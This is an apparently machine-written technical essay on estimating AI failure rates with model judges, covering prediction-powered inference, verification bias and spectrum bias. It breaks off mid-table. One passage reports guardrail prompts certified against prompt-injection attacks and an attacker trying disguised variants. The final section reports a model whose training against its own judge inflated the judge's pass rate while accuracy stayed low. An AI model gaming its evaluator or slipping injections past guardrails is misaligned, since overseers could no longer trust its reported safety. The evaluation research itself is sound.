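Judging more outputs can't make up for a shortage of human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, however many outputs the judge labels, tuned PPI makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They also prove that, with random samples and yes-or-no verdicts, no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. In the worked example, r² is about 0.20, so the 500 human labels can be worth at most about 626. Judging 10,000 outputs already makes them worth about 620.

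Their main result applies when the judge is right at least half the time but is no more accurate than the evaluated model, meaning that it disagrees with people at least as often as the model fails. In that case r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

If a judge's disagreements with human labels are at least as numerous as the failures, at most half of its flags are real. Missed failures count towards both totals. The remaining disagreements are false alarms, and the remaining failures are the ones the judge caught, so there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures. Only human labels can establish how many of the flags are real.

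The proof for yes-or-no verdicts needs one more step. In a group of outputs with failure rate q, the human labels have variance q(1 − q), which is at least q/2 when q is at most one half, as it is for both the flagged and the unflagged outputs here. Averaging over the two groups leaves a variance of at least θ/2 per label. Without the judge, the variance is θ(1 − θ), which is less than θ, so the judge can't remove more than half of it.

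The best judge under this restriction catches every failure and raises one false alarm per failure. If 3% of outputs are failures, it flags 6%, and the variance per label falls from 0.029 to 0.015. Most judges that meet the restriction reduce the variance less. The judge in the worked example missed a third of the failures and raised two false alarms for every failure it caught.

In some settings the limit is much lower than two. Suppose the judge and the model answer the same yes-or-no questions, the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ, and the model is right whenever the judge is. Then every answer the judge marks wrong is actually right, and whenever the model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer right. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this setting each human label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. Without correction,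 the judge would rank such models in reverse order, because a better model would disagree with it more often.

In safety tests, whether the condition for the limit holds depends more on how rare failures are than on how capable the judge is. A judge that agrees with people on 99% of outputs errs on 1%, so it counts as less accurate than a model that fails on 0.3%. A high agreement rate also doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels, since a judge can achieve one by passing almost every output. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that if the judge errs ε times as often as the model fails, with ε no more than 1, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. For a tenfold reduction with a model that fails 0.3% of the time, the judge would have to disagree with people on at most 0.06% of outputs.

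Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that PPI could multiply the effective number of labels on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, leading models from 2024 judged one another by comparing answers. The factor was below two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation had usually reported gains of less than 50%, and always less than 100%.

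There are several ways around the limit.

- The judge's task may be easier than the model's, or there may be enough data to train a specialised judge. When failures are rare, r² is roughly the judge's sensitivity times its precision. A monitor with 84% recall and 81% precision, the figures OpenAI reported on its validation set, would make each label worth about three if both held in real use.
- The evaluated model may be weaker than the judge. Companies often deploy weaker models to save money, and these models still need testing.
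- People can label some groups of outputs more heavily than others, as in the example above. Grouping alone may not achieve much. When Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects, a judge weaker than the evaluated model did not exceed a factor of two in any subject.
- The judge can report a probability instead of a verdict. This always helped in their MMLU experiment, but PPI has the same limit of two if the probabilities, after recalibration, are no more accurate than the model.

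The limit also holds only for methods that are unbiased for every possible judge, so it does not apply to an evaluator who already knows s and f and uses the Rogan-Gladen formula.

### Where the intervals fail

PPI is unbiased at any sample size, but the usual confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation that may be poor when people have labelled few failures. *"You" Is Not Toxic* found this problem when estimating toxicity in online comments. Some of its estimates were skewed because they depended on a handful of toxic comments from small threads, and the standard intervals contained the true value too rarely.

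The choice of approximation can affect the bound more than the judge does. In the worked example, the bell-curve formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 4.3% from human labels alone and 4.1% from tuned PPI. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound from human labels alone is 4.6%. If a report replaced the exact bound with the tuned one, most of the half-point drop would come from using a less cautious formula rather than from the judge.

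Tuned PPI can also be less precise than human labels alone, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ can reduce precision more than the judge improves it. PPI++ was introduced with the claim that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but the proof concerns large samples. For small samples, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with bell-shaped data and unlimited judging, tuned PPI is more precise than human labels alone only if r exceeds 1/√(m − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.10 with 100. In their example with yes-or-no labels, the best method depended on the judge's accuracy when there were 20 labels, but with 50, PPI++ was best across the whole range they considered plausible.

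Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate introduces a small bias and makes the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. This removes the bias, but because each λ comes from only half the labels, the judge has to be somewhat better before using it helps.

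Similar problems arise when an evaluator uses the labels to choose or train the judge. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, computes a 95% upper bound for each, and reports the lowest. If the bounds were independent, the chance that at least one was too low would be 40%. Because they share the same human labels, the chance is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%. Using data on house prices, Song and colleagues trained a predictor on the same labels that they used for the correction. Its errors looked smaller than they were, and the intervals contained the true value less often than stated.

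The simplest solution is to develop the judge on labels that aren't used for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) wastes fewer labels by training on one part, correcting with the rest, and then rotating the parts. Its intervals require the predictions to stabilize quickly enough as the sample grows. According to the paper, this is hard to verify for complex models, but the intervals performed correctly in its experiments.

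### Bounds that hold in small samples

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also prove a version of PPI that does not depend on large samples. It combines any valid interval for the judge's average with any valid interval for the correction, with error allowances that add up to 5%. Since θ is the flagged share plus the share of missed failures minus the share of false alarms, an evaluator can compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each of these three shares and divide the 5% equally among them.

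In the worked example, this gives an upper bound of about 6.6%, compared with 4.6% from an exact test of the human labels alone. The method is valid, but here the evaluator would get a tighter bound without the judge. Better intervals for bounded quantities are tighter because they use more of the permitted error probability. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a widely used family of these intervals, based on betting against a hypothesis.

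*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) extends the betting approach to use a judge. An e-value is a score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so a score of 20 is enough to reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence.

To certify a model, the evaluator tries to reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is at least some limit θ₀. The score starts at 1. If people label every output, the evaluator multiplies the score after each one by

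1 + w(θ₀ − y),

where w is the size of the bet. An acceptable output raises the score slightly and a failure lowers it. If the failure rate really is θ₀ or more, the factor averages at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow.

The prediction-powered version replaces y with the judge's verdict v for most outputs. People label each output with probability c. When they do, the evaluator subtracts the judge's factor from the human factor, divides the result by c, and adds it to the judge's factor. Dividing by c compensates for the outputs that people don't label, so on average the result is the factor that the human label would have given. The judge's bias therefore cancels, as in ordinary PPI.

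This approach lets the evaluator check the score after every output and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checking would raise the chance of a false certificate above 5%. The evaluator can also improve the judge as labels arrive, without setting any aside for training, provided that each verdict uses only earlier labels.

The bets must be small, however, because the score could become negative if w were larger than about c. Even with a perfect judge, certifying a model that never fails takes about 3/θ₀ human labels, the same number as without a judge. A judge helps more when the true failure rate is closer to the limit. For a model that fails 3% of the time and a limit of 5%, a perfect judge would typically reduce the number of human labels needed from about 610 to about 150.

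Csillag and colleagues tested the method on fully labelled data but gave it only a few of the labels. In one experiment, they used survey answers to estimate how many people had diabetes, with about 1% of the cases labelled. Their interval was narrower than ordinary PPI's, even though it does not rely on a large-sample approximation. They suggest this is because ordinary PPI had to reserve some labels for training the predictor.

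In another experiment, they monitored a forest-type classifier with about 0.5% of cases labelled. They tested the hypothesis that its error rate had risen no more than a set tolerance above its earlier level, so a high score was a warning instead of a certificate. When nothing changed, the method raised no alarm. When they gradually corrupted the labels, it raised the alarm much sooner than a test that used only the labelled cases. A version that used the predictions without correction raised the alarm even sooner, but before the error rate had exceeded the tolerance.

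*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds e-values from conformal prediction sets instead of single predictions. Its intervals for the prevalence of phishing attacks were about as good as those from existing methods. The method loses little statistical power when the prediction sets are small and rarely wrong, so it too requires an accurate judge.

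## Why rare failures are hardest to certify

When a model fails only once in 1,000 outputs, most of the outputs that a labeller flags are harmless. A sample large enough to measure the flagged rate may contain no failures, so the evaluator can't use it to measure the labeller's sensitivity. People can weed out the false alarms with fairly little effort by reading the flagged outputs, but finding out how many failures the labeller missed takes much more effort.

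### False alarms swamp real failures

Suppose a labeller catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs, and the model fails 0.1% of the time. Among 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures, and the labeller flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other outputs. In total, it flags 1.09% of outputs, and only about 8% of those are failures.

The same labeller looks very different at other failure rates.

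| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 1.00% | None |

A model that fails 0.1% of the time and a model that never fails have flagged rates only 0.09 percentage points apart. To tell them apart with the Rogan-Gladen correction, an evaluator must know the false-positive rate very precisely. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.03 points takes

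0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0003² = 110,000

outputs that people have labelled as non-failures. Even if everything else were known exactly, the 95% interval for the failure rate would still run from about 0.03% to 0.17%.

People could get the same precision without the labeller by labelling a random sample of about 8,800 of the model's own outputs. Lee and colleagues showed that a labeller helps only if its false-positive rate is below the model's failure rate. Here the false-positive rate is ten times higher than the failure rate.

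### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recount a dispute early in the Covid pandemic that depended on the same arithmetic. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 tested positive (1.5%). After adjusting for differences between the participants and the county's population, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as official cases, and a much lower death rate among the infected than other studies had found.

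The researchers had estimated the test's false-positive rate from 401 blood samples that predated the epidemic. Two tested positive, a rate of 0.5%. Of 122 samples from confirmed patients, 103 tested positive, a sensitivity of 84%. Without the population adjustment, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of

(1.50% − 0.50%) / (84.4% − 0.5%) ≈ 1.2%.

But with 2 false alarms in 401 runs, the exact 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0.06% to 1.8%. The survey's 1.5% positive rate lies inside that interval, so all 50 positives could have been false alarms. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the share of positives that were real could plausibly be almost anything from 0 to 1.

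Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the counts with a model that treated the prevalence and both error rates as unknown. Their 95% interval for the prevalence was 0% to 1.8%, so the data were consistent with both the original claim and almost no infections. Testing more residents would have helped only a little, because the 401 old blood samples account for about 72% of the variance in the 1.2% estimate.

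The choice of interval mattered too. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* simulated surveys with the same sample sizes and error rates. The standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time, and less often when there were fewer known negatives. Intervals that combined separate Clopper-Pearson bounds practically always contained the true prevalence but were about 45% longer. On the survey's own data, the standard interval was 0.3% to 2.2% and the combined one was 0.1% to 2.8%.

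The survey team later gathered more evidence about the test. *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), the published version, combined 14 assessments of the test's false-positive rate with four of its sensitivity, and reported an interval of 0.7% to 1.8% for unweighted prevalence. That interval is too narrow if the test's error rates varied between assessments. Gelman and Carpenter had objected for this reason to pooling an earlier set, which had 13 assessments of the false-positive rate and three of the sensitivity. When they let the error rates vary, they got 0.1% to 2.1% under fairly strong assumptions about the amount of variation, and 0% to 16% under weak ones. The upper limit reached 16% because three assessments were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity.

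### When the labelled sample contains no failures

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.6%, which is valid but six times the true rate. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ, of zero if every human label is 0, because the labels then have no covariance with the verdicts. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate.

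The original version, with λ = 1, can fail in the other direction. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge has flagged 1.09% of 100,000 outputs, and people label another 100. About a third of the time, neither the people nor the judge will find a failure in those 100. The correction and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the method returns the judge's raw flagged rate, with a 95% interval of 1.03% to 1.15% that excludes the true rate.

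Neither result contradicts the theory, since the usual intervals are meant for large samples. When failures are rare, several hundred labels can still be far too few, because the intervals' reliability depends on how many failures and disagreements those labels contain.

### Verification bias

People can save labour by reading only the flagged outputs. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs instead of 100,000 and find 90 failures. If their labels are correct, this removes all the false alarms and shows that about 0.09% of outputs are failures that the labeller caught.

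Having people review only the responses that a labeller flags puts no upper limit on the failure rate. If they find 90 failures this way among 100,000 responses, the true rate could be 0.1% with a labeller that flags 90% of failures, or 1% with one that flags 9%. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have this limitation because people read only the responses that one judge had flagged.

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, so studies of a scan's accuracy mostly include people with abnormal scans. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, after a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognizing it. In a later review of 112 studies, 54% had the bias.

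Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and doctors biopsy 75 of them and find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and doctors biopsy 40 of them and find 5 cancers. The scans were abnormal for 50 of the 55 cancers found, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

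The Begg-Greenes correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the 75 had cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably did. One eighth of the 40 had cancer, which suggests 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that within each group, chance alone determines who has a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had other symptoms, the rate of one eighth is too high for the rest. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) write in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the available data cannot test this assumption. They also explain why reviewing flagged cases is enough to estimate precision. If the decision to check a case depends only on the test result, the estimated share of positives that are real is unbiased, but the estimate of sensitivity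 is biased.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure depends on very few patients. If doctors had found two cancers among the 40 instead of five, it would have been 77%. One cancer would have given 87%, and none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, don't help, because no resample can contain a missed case if the data contain none.

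### Auditing the unflagged outputs

An evaluator can avoid verification bias by having people review every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The true failure rate is the share of all outputs that are flagged failures plus the share that are unflagged failures, and this two-stage audit measures each share separately.

Nearly all of the work is in reading the unflagged outputs. By the 3/n rule, showing that missed failures make up less than 0.01% of outputs requires reading about 30,000 unflagged outputs and finding no failures. The labeller in the example misses 10 failures in every 100,000 outputs, so a sample of 30,000 would contain about three on average, and the labeller would pass this test only about 5% of the time. A labeller that missed one failure in every 100,000 outputs would pass about 74% of the time.

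The audit is still better than ignoring the labeller. With 1,089 flags and 30,000 unflagged outputs, its estimate of the failure rate has a standard error of 0.011 percentage points, compared with 0.018 for a plain random sample requiring the same human effort. A random sample would need 2.6 times as many labels to match the audit's precision.

Having people check the flags and a second model judge check the unflagged sample saves money, but the second judge can miss the same failures as the first. De Groot and colleagues describe the medical equivalent, which they call differential verification. The plan in one study of a simple test for elbow fractures was to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone those who tested negative, though a telephone call can miss a small fracture. In practice, 181 of the patients who tested negative also had X-rays. Using those patients to correct the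 results, de Groot and colleagues found that a negative test was less reliable than the study had reported, and fell short of the intended 97% reliability.

### Sampling by score

Many labellers give a score as well as a verdict, and missed failures may tend to score just below the threshold. An evaluator can label more of these borderline outputs and weight the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

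Suppose 100,000 unflagged outputs contain ten failures, with eight among the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs and two among the other 95,000. People can label 10,000 outputs. If they choose them at random, they will find about one failure. Each failure they find counts as ten in the estimated total, because they label one output in ten, and the estimate has a standard error of 9.5 failures. If they instead label all 5,000 highest-scoring outputs and a random one in 19 of the others, the standard error falls to 6.

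This gain depends on the score. If only two of the ten failures were borderline, the standard error would rise to 12, and the evaluator would have done better with a random sample. Every output must also have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for outputs that could never be selected.

Weighted sampling improves a guarantee less than it improves an estimate. The weighted sample will most likely find the eight borderline failures and no others. But finding no failures in one nineteenth of the other 95,000 outputs shows only, with 95% confidence, that those outputs contain at most about 55 failures. Adding the eight already found gives an upper bound of about 63 in total. A random sample that found one failure would give an upper bound of about 45. Showing that low-scoring outputs are safe without assuming that the score is reliable requires labelling many of them.

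Experiments confirm that the usual intervals are unreliable in this situation. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients whose chance of a definitive check rose from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test results to 34% for the highest. Nominal 95% intervals for the area under the ROC curve contained the true value only 77% of the time. Checking 60% of patients instead of 10% raised this coverage to 93%, but it fell to 67% when almost none of the 60% checked had low results. Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose which cases people label, reports "severe undercoverage" on one dataset and attributes it to the difficulty of rare events.

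### Measuring sensitivity on collected failures

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the labeller catches, so evaluators can estimate it without a random sample of outputs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 50,000 random outputs to find 50 failures. They could instead collect 50 failures from incident reports and earlier tests, or write them, and count how many the labeller catches.

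In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) do this for guardrails, which are filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Their guardrail is a general chat model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". They bound its missed-attack rate, 1 − s, by applying the Clopper-Pearson bound to attacks held out from prompt development. They aim to show with 90% confidence that this rate is below 10%, 20% or 30%.

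Their simpler method writes 20 candidate prompts and tests them all on the same attacks. Because testing 20 prompts gives more chances for one to pass by luck, the method allows each bound only a 0.5% chance of error. This makes small sets of attacks hard to use. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification, and a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) to get a certified miss rate of no more than 10%. None of the 20 prompts qualified with either of the two models used as judges. In another dataset, with 903 attacks, a prompt could miss about 7% and still qualify.

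A second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results. This would ordinarily invalidate the bound, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the certification data. The method therefore gives the search only limited information about those results and makes the bounds stricter to compensate for each use of them. It certified a prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while the simpler method did so in eight of them.

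Jawad and colleagues split one dataset at random 50 times and repeated the procedure at two target levels. Every prompt they certified stayed within its limit on attacks that had not been used to certify it.

But those attacks came from the same collection, so the test could not show whether the collection resembles the attacks a deployed system will face. In the first dataset they tested, each attack is an instruction hidden in an ordinary document. In another, a red-teaming tool generated about a third of the attacks. The researchers say the certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks changes, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. They separately gave an attacker up to 100 disguised versions of each of 30 attacks. With a prompt certified at 10%, no more than 7% of the attacks had at least one version that got through. With a prompt from a standard optimizer, 80% did within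 40 attempts.

Even a limit of 30% missed attacks could support a useful bound on a failure rate. The minimum sensitivity, t, is then 70%, and dividing an upper bound on the flagged rate by 0.7 raises that bound by only 43%. The certificate alone does not bound the failure rate, because it contains no information about how often attacks or failures occur.

### Combining the bounds

The U/t bound has to allow for error in both U and t. Suppose a labeller catches 45 of 50 known failures and then flags none of 1,000 random outputs, and the evaluator allows each bound a 2.5% chance of error.

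- The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the sensitivity is 78%.
- The upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.37%.

With at least 95% confidence, the true failure rate is therefore at most 0.37%/0.78, or 0.47%. The upper bound would be 0.33% if the evaluator knew that the sensitivity was 90%.

The evaluator can split the 5% unequally if they choose the split before seeing the results. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the flagged rate and 1% for the sensitivity lowers the bound from 0.47% to 0.42%. Collecting more known failures also helps only a little. If the labeller caught 450 of 500 known failures, the equal split would give about 0.42%. If the labeller flagged none of 10,000 tested outputs, the bound would fall from 0.47% to about 0.05%.

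But a labeller with a false-positive rate of 1% will almost always flag at least one of 1,000 outputs. People can solve this by reviewing the flags and counting only confirmed failures. In the running example, reviewers confirm 90 failures among 100,000 outputs, which gives an upper bound of 0.111% on the rate of confirmed failures. Dividing by 0.78 gives a bound of 0.14% on the true failure rate.

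This takes about 1,100 human labels, plus the work of collecting 50 failures. The two-stage audit would typically need 31,000 labels to give about the same bound. The evaluator avoids the extra labelling by assuming that the labeller catches at least as large a share of failures in real use as in the collection.

### Constructed and natural failures

Medical researchers have good reason to distrust this assumption. A cancer test may catch most advanced tumours but few early ones, so its sensitivity depends on who takes it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this problem, now called spectrum bias, in 1978. It is worst when a study compares severely ill patients with healthy people and leaves out everyone in between. Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues later found that studies of unrepresentative patients tended to overestimate how well tests worked.

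Failures written for a test may, like the advanced tumours, be easier to detect than natural ones. Their author tends to choose blatant examples, because each one has to be a definite failure, and can include only kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. The labeller in the earlier example, which catches 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, would catch about 45 of 50 constructed failures if nearly all of them were blatant. If natural failures were half blatant and half subtle, its sensitivity in real use would be 57.5%, and the bound from 1,000 unflagged outputs should be 0.64% instead of 0.47%. OpenAI's test of its coding monitor on simulated new kinds of misbehaviour suggests that sensitivity can fall this much on unfamiliar failures.

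Constructed failures may also be too similar to each other. The Clopper-Pearson bound treats the 50 as independent draws. If they are five variations on each of ten templates, and the labeller gives every variation of a template the same label, 45 out of 50 is no better evidence than nine out of ten. The lower bound on the sensitivity then falls from 78% to about 55%, and the bound on the failure rate rises to 0.66%.

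A small audit of unflagged outputs can catch a serious mismatch. In the running example, people confirmed 90 failures among 100,000 outputs. If the sensitivity in real use is at least 78%, the labeller missed at most about 25 others, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs has at most a 3% chance of containing two or more of them. If the sensitivity is only 20%, the labeller missed 360, and the chance is 88%. Finding two failures in 1,000 unflagged outputs would be strong evidence that the collected failures were too easy.

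The same audit would probably not detect a moderate mismatch. If the sensitivity were 57.5%, the true failure rate would be about 0.16%, slightly above the 0.14% that the evaluator had certified, but the sample would have only about a 15% chance of containing two or more failures. Detecting this gap reliably would require labelling many thousands more unflagged cases, which would offset much of the labelling saved by using collected failures.

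## Using one labeller across models, datasets and training

A labeller that catches most collected failures may catch a smaller share of those that occur naturally. The same problem arises when an evaluator measures s and f on one set of outputs and applies them to another, such as a newer model's answers. Evaluators may be tempted to reuse error rates because doing so requires no new human labels.

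Suppose that two models both fail 5% of the time and that a labeller catches 90% of the failures of each. It wrongly flags 4% of the first model's other outputs, but 6% of the second's. It will then flag 8.3% of the first model's outputs and 10.2% of the second's. An evaluator who corrects the second figure with the first model's error rates gets

(0.102 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 7.2%.

The second model now appears to fail 44% more often than the first, although they are equally safe. Collecting more calibration labels for the first model would not remove this error.

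### What each correction needs

The Rogan-Gladen estimator needs s and f to be the same in the calibration and test sets, but the failure rate can differ. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs both sets to come from the same distribution.

Calibration sets are often old, or designed to study a judge's mistakes, so they may contain an unusual share of failures. Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In a simulation, half of the test outputs were failures, while the share in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. The judge's error rates were the same in both sets. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

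The judge again had a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flagged 40% of the test outputs. In the calibration set, where 25% of outputs were failures, its missed failures and false positives cancel out. The PPI correction is therefore zero, and the estimate is 40% instead of the true rate of 50%. Rogan-Gladen gives (40 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 50%. This is a fair objection to using PPI with an old calibration set, but not to using it with a random sample of the outputs under test.

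The simulation assumes that the judge's errors do not depend on content. If they do, s and f vary with the mix of outputs. In the opening example, the labeller might wrongly flag 2% of short acceptable outputs and 8% of long ones. Its false-positive rate would then be 4% on the first model if two thirds of that model's acceptable outputs are short, and 6% on the second if only one third are.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. That would solve the problem here, but the evaluator needs human labels in every group and has to know which features affect the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) takes a more general approach, which requires only that a calibration learned on one model be right on average for another. The paper calls this condition "transport", and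 evaluators can check it by auditing the new model.

### The same judge on two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons between two models that use the labeller's error rates from only one of them. If those rates differ between the models, the difference distorts the corrected rate just as an estimation error in s or f would, so the distortion is largest when J is low.

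Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by five percentage points. With J at 0.3 on the first model, the shared correction became steadily more biased as J on the second model rose. By the time the second model's J reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than a comparison using the judge's raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

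Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The shared correction used human-style reference labels for Qwen only, as a developer might do when testing a challenger against an existing model. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

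| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, labels for both models | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

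In biology, the judge's J was 0.18 on Gemma 3 and 0.53 on Qwen. It rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's. Correcting Gemma 3's results with Qwen's error rates therefore counted nearly all of these extra rejections as real mistakes, and gave an estimated failure rate of 58% when the true rate was 23%. This made Gemma 3 look much worse than Qwen, although it was the better model, and the confidence interval excluded its true failure rate by a wide margin.

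Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but J was so low for Gemma 3 that the interval was useless. Tuned PPI gave the right direction with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models, but it overstated the difference. With twice as many labels, its interval excluded the true value. Both PPI results used the same random split of the questions, so an unrepresentative calibration set could have affected both.

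Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and J for each model, and the difference in J between models with its confidence interval. In biology, these figures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics they did not, because the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still found a difference between two almost equally accurate models. Fiedler therefore uses these figures to detect possible problems with a judge, not to rule them out.

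The labeller's error rates can also change in a harmful way without changing J. If the labeller in the opening example had a sensitivity of 92% on the second model, with f still at 6%, J would be 0.86 for both models, but the borrowed error rates would give a failure rate of 7.3% instead of 5%. For rare failures, evaluators should look at the difference in f itself.

### New datasets and new versions

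Error rates can vary just as much between subjects. Fiedler measured a J of 0.64 in mathematics, 0.39 in law, 0.37 in engineering and 0.18 in biology for the same judge assessing the same model, Gemma 3. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. The best judge on a public benchmark may therefore be mediocre at an evaluator's own task.

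A small change to a product can alter a judge's error rates enough to make an improvement look like a decline. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 5% of bad outputs from both versions, but wrongly rejects 13% of the new version's good outputs, compared with 10% of the old version's. As a result, the new version's pass rate is 0.25 percentage points lower. Human labels from both versions can reveal the bias.

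### Filtering and measuring with the same labeller

Developers often use a labeller to block bad outputs before users see them. If the labeller always gives the same output the same label, and developers use it again to measure how many failures remain, it will find none because it has already blocked every output it would flag.

Suppose the model fails 2% of the time, and the filter catches 90% of failures and wrongly blocks 5% of other outputs. Of every 100,000 outputs, 200 are failures that pass the filter and 93,100 are acceptable outputs that pass. The failure rate among the outputs that users see is

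200 / 93,300 = 0.21%.

The filter has cut the failure rate by about nine tenths. But an evaluator who runs the same labeller on 10,000 of the remaining outputs will find no failures and report a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, a seventh of the true rate. If the original model had failed 20% of the time, the evaluator would report the same 0.03%, even though 2.6% of the remaining outputs would be failures.

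Dividing by the labeller's sensitivity doesn't help, because the 90% figure applied to the original outputs. Among the outputs that passed, the labeller's sensitivity is zero. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative failure rate.

A second labeller is only a partial remedy, because labellers tend to share errors. If two labellers each catch 90% of failures and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second catches only 45% of the failures that the first missed. An evaluator who divided by 90% instead of 45% would report an upper bound half as high as it should be.

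### Training against a model judge

Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the judge misses a certain kind of failure, training can make that kind more common. The judge's sensitivity then falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics questions and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the test set, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, the same as before.

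With wrong answers counted as failures, the judge's sensitivity fell from 35% to 9%, while its false-positive rate stayed near 4%. An evaluator who used the old error rates to correct the new flagged rate would have estimated that about 8% of the answers were wrong, when 80% actually were.

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's verdicts did not become inflated in this way. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy also depended on how often the model was wrong. With normal step-by-step reasoning, about 84% of answers were correct before training, and the pass rate ended up only about 9 points above the true accuracy.

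Other judges that had played no part in training also became less sensitive.

| Judge | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after training |
|---|---|---|
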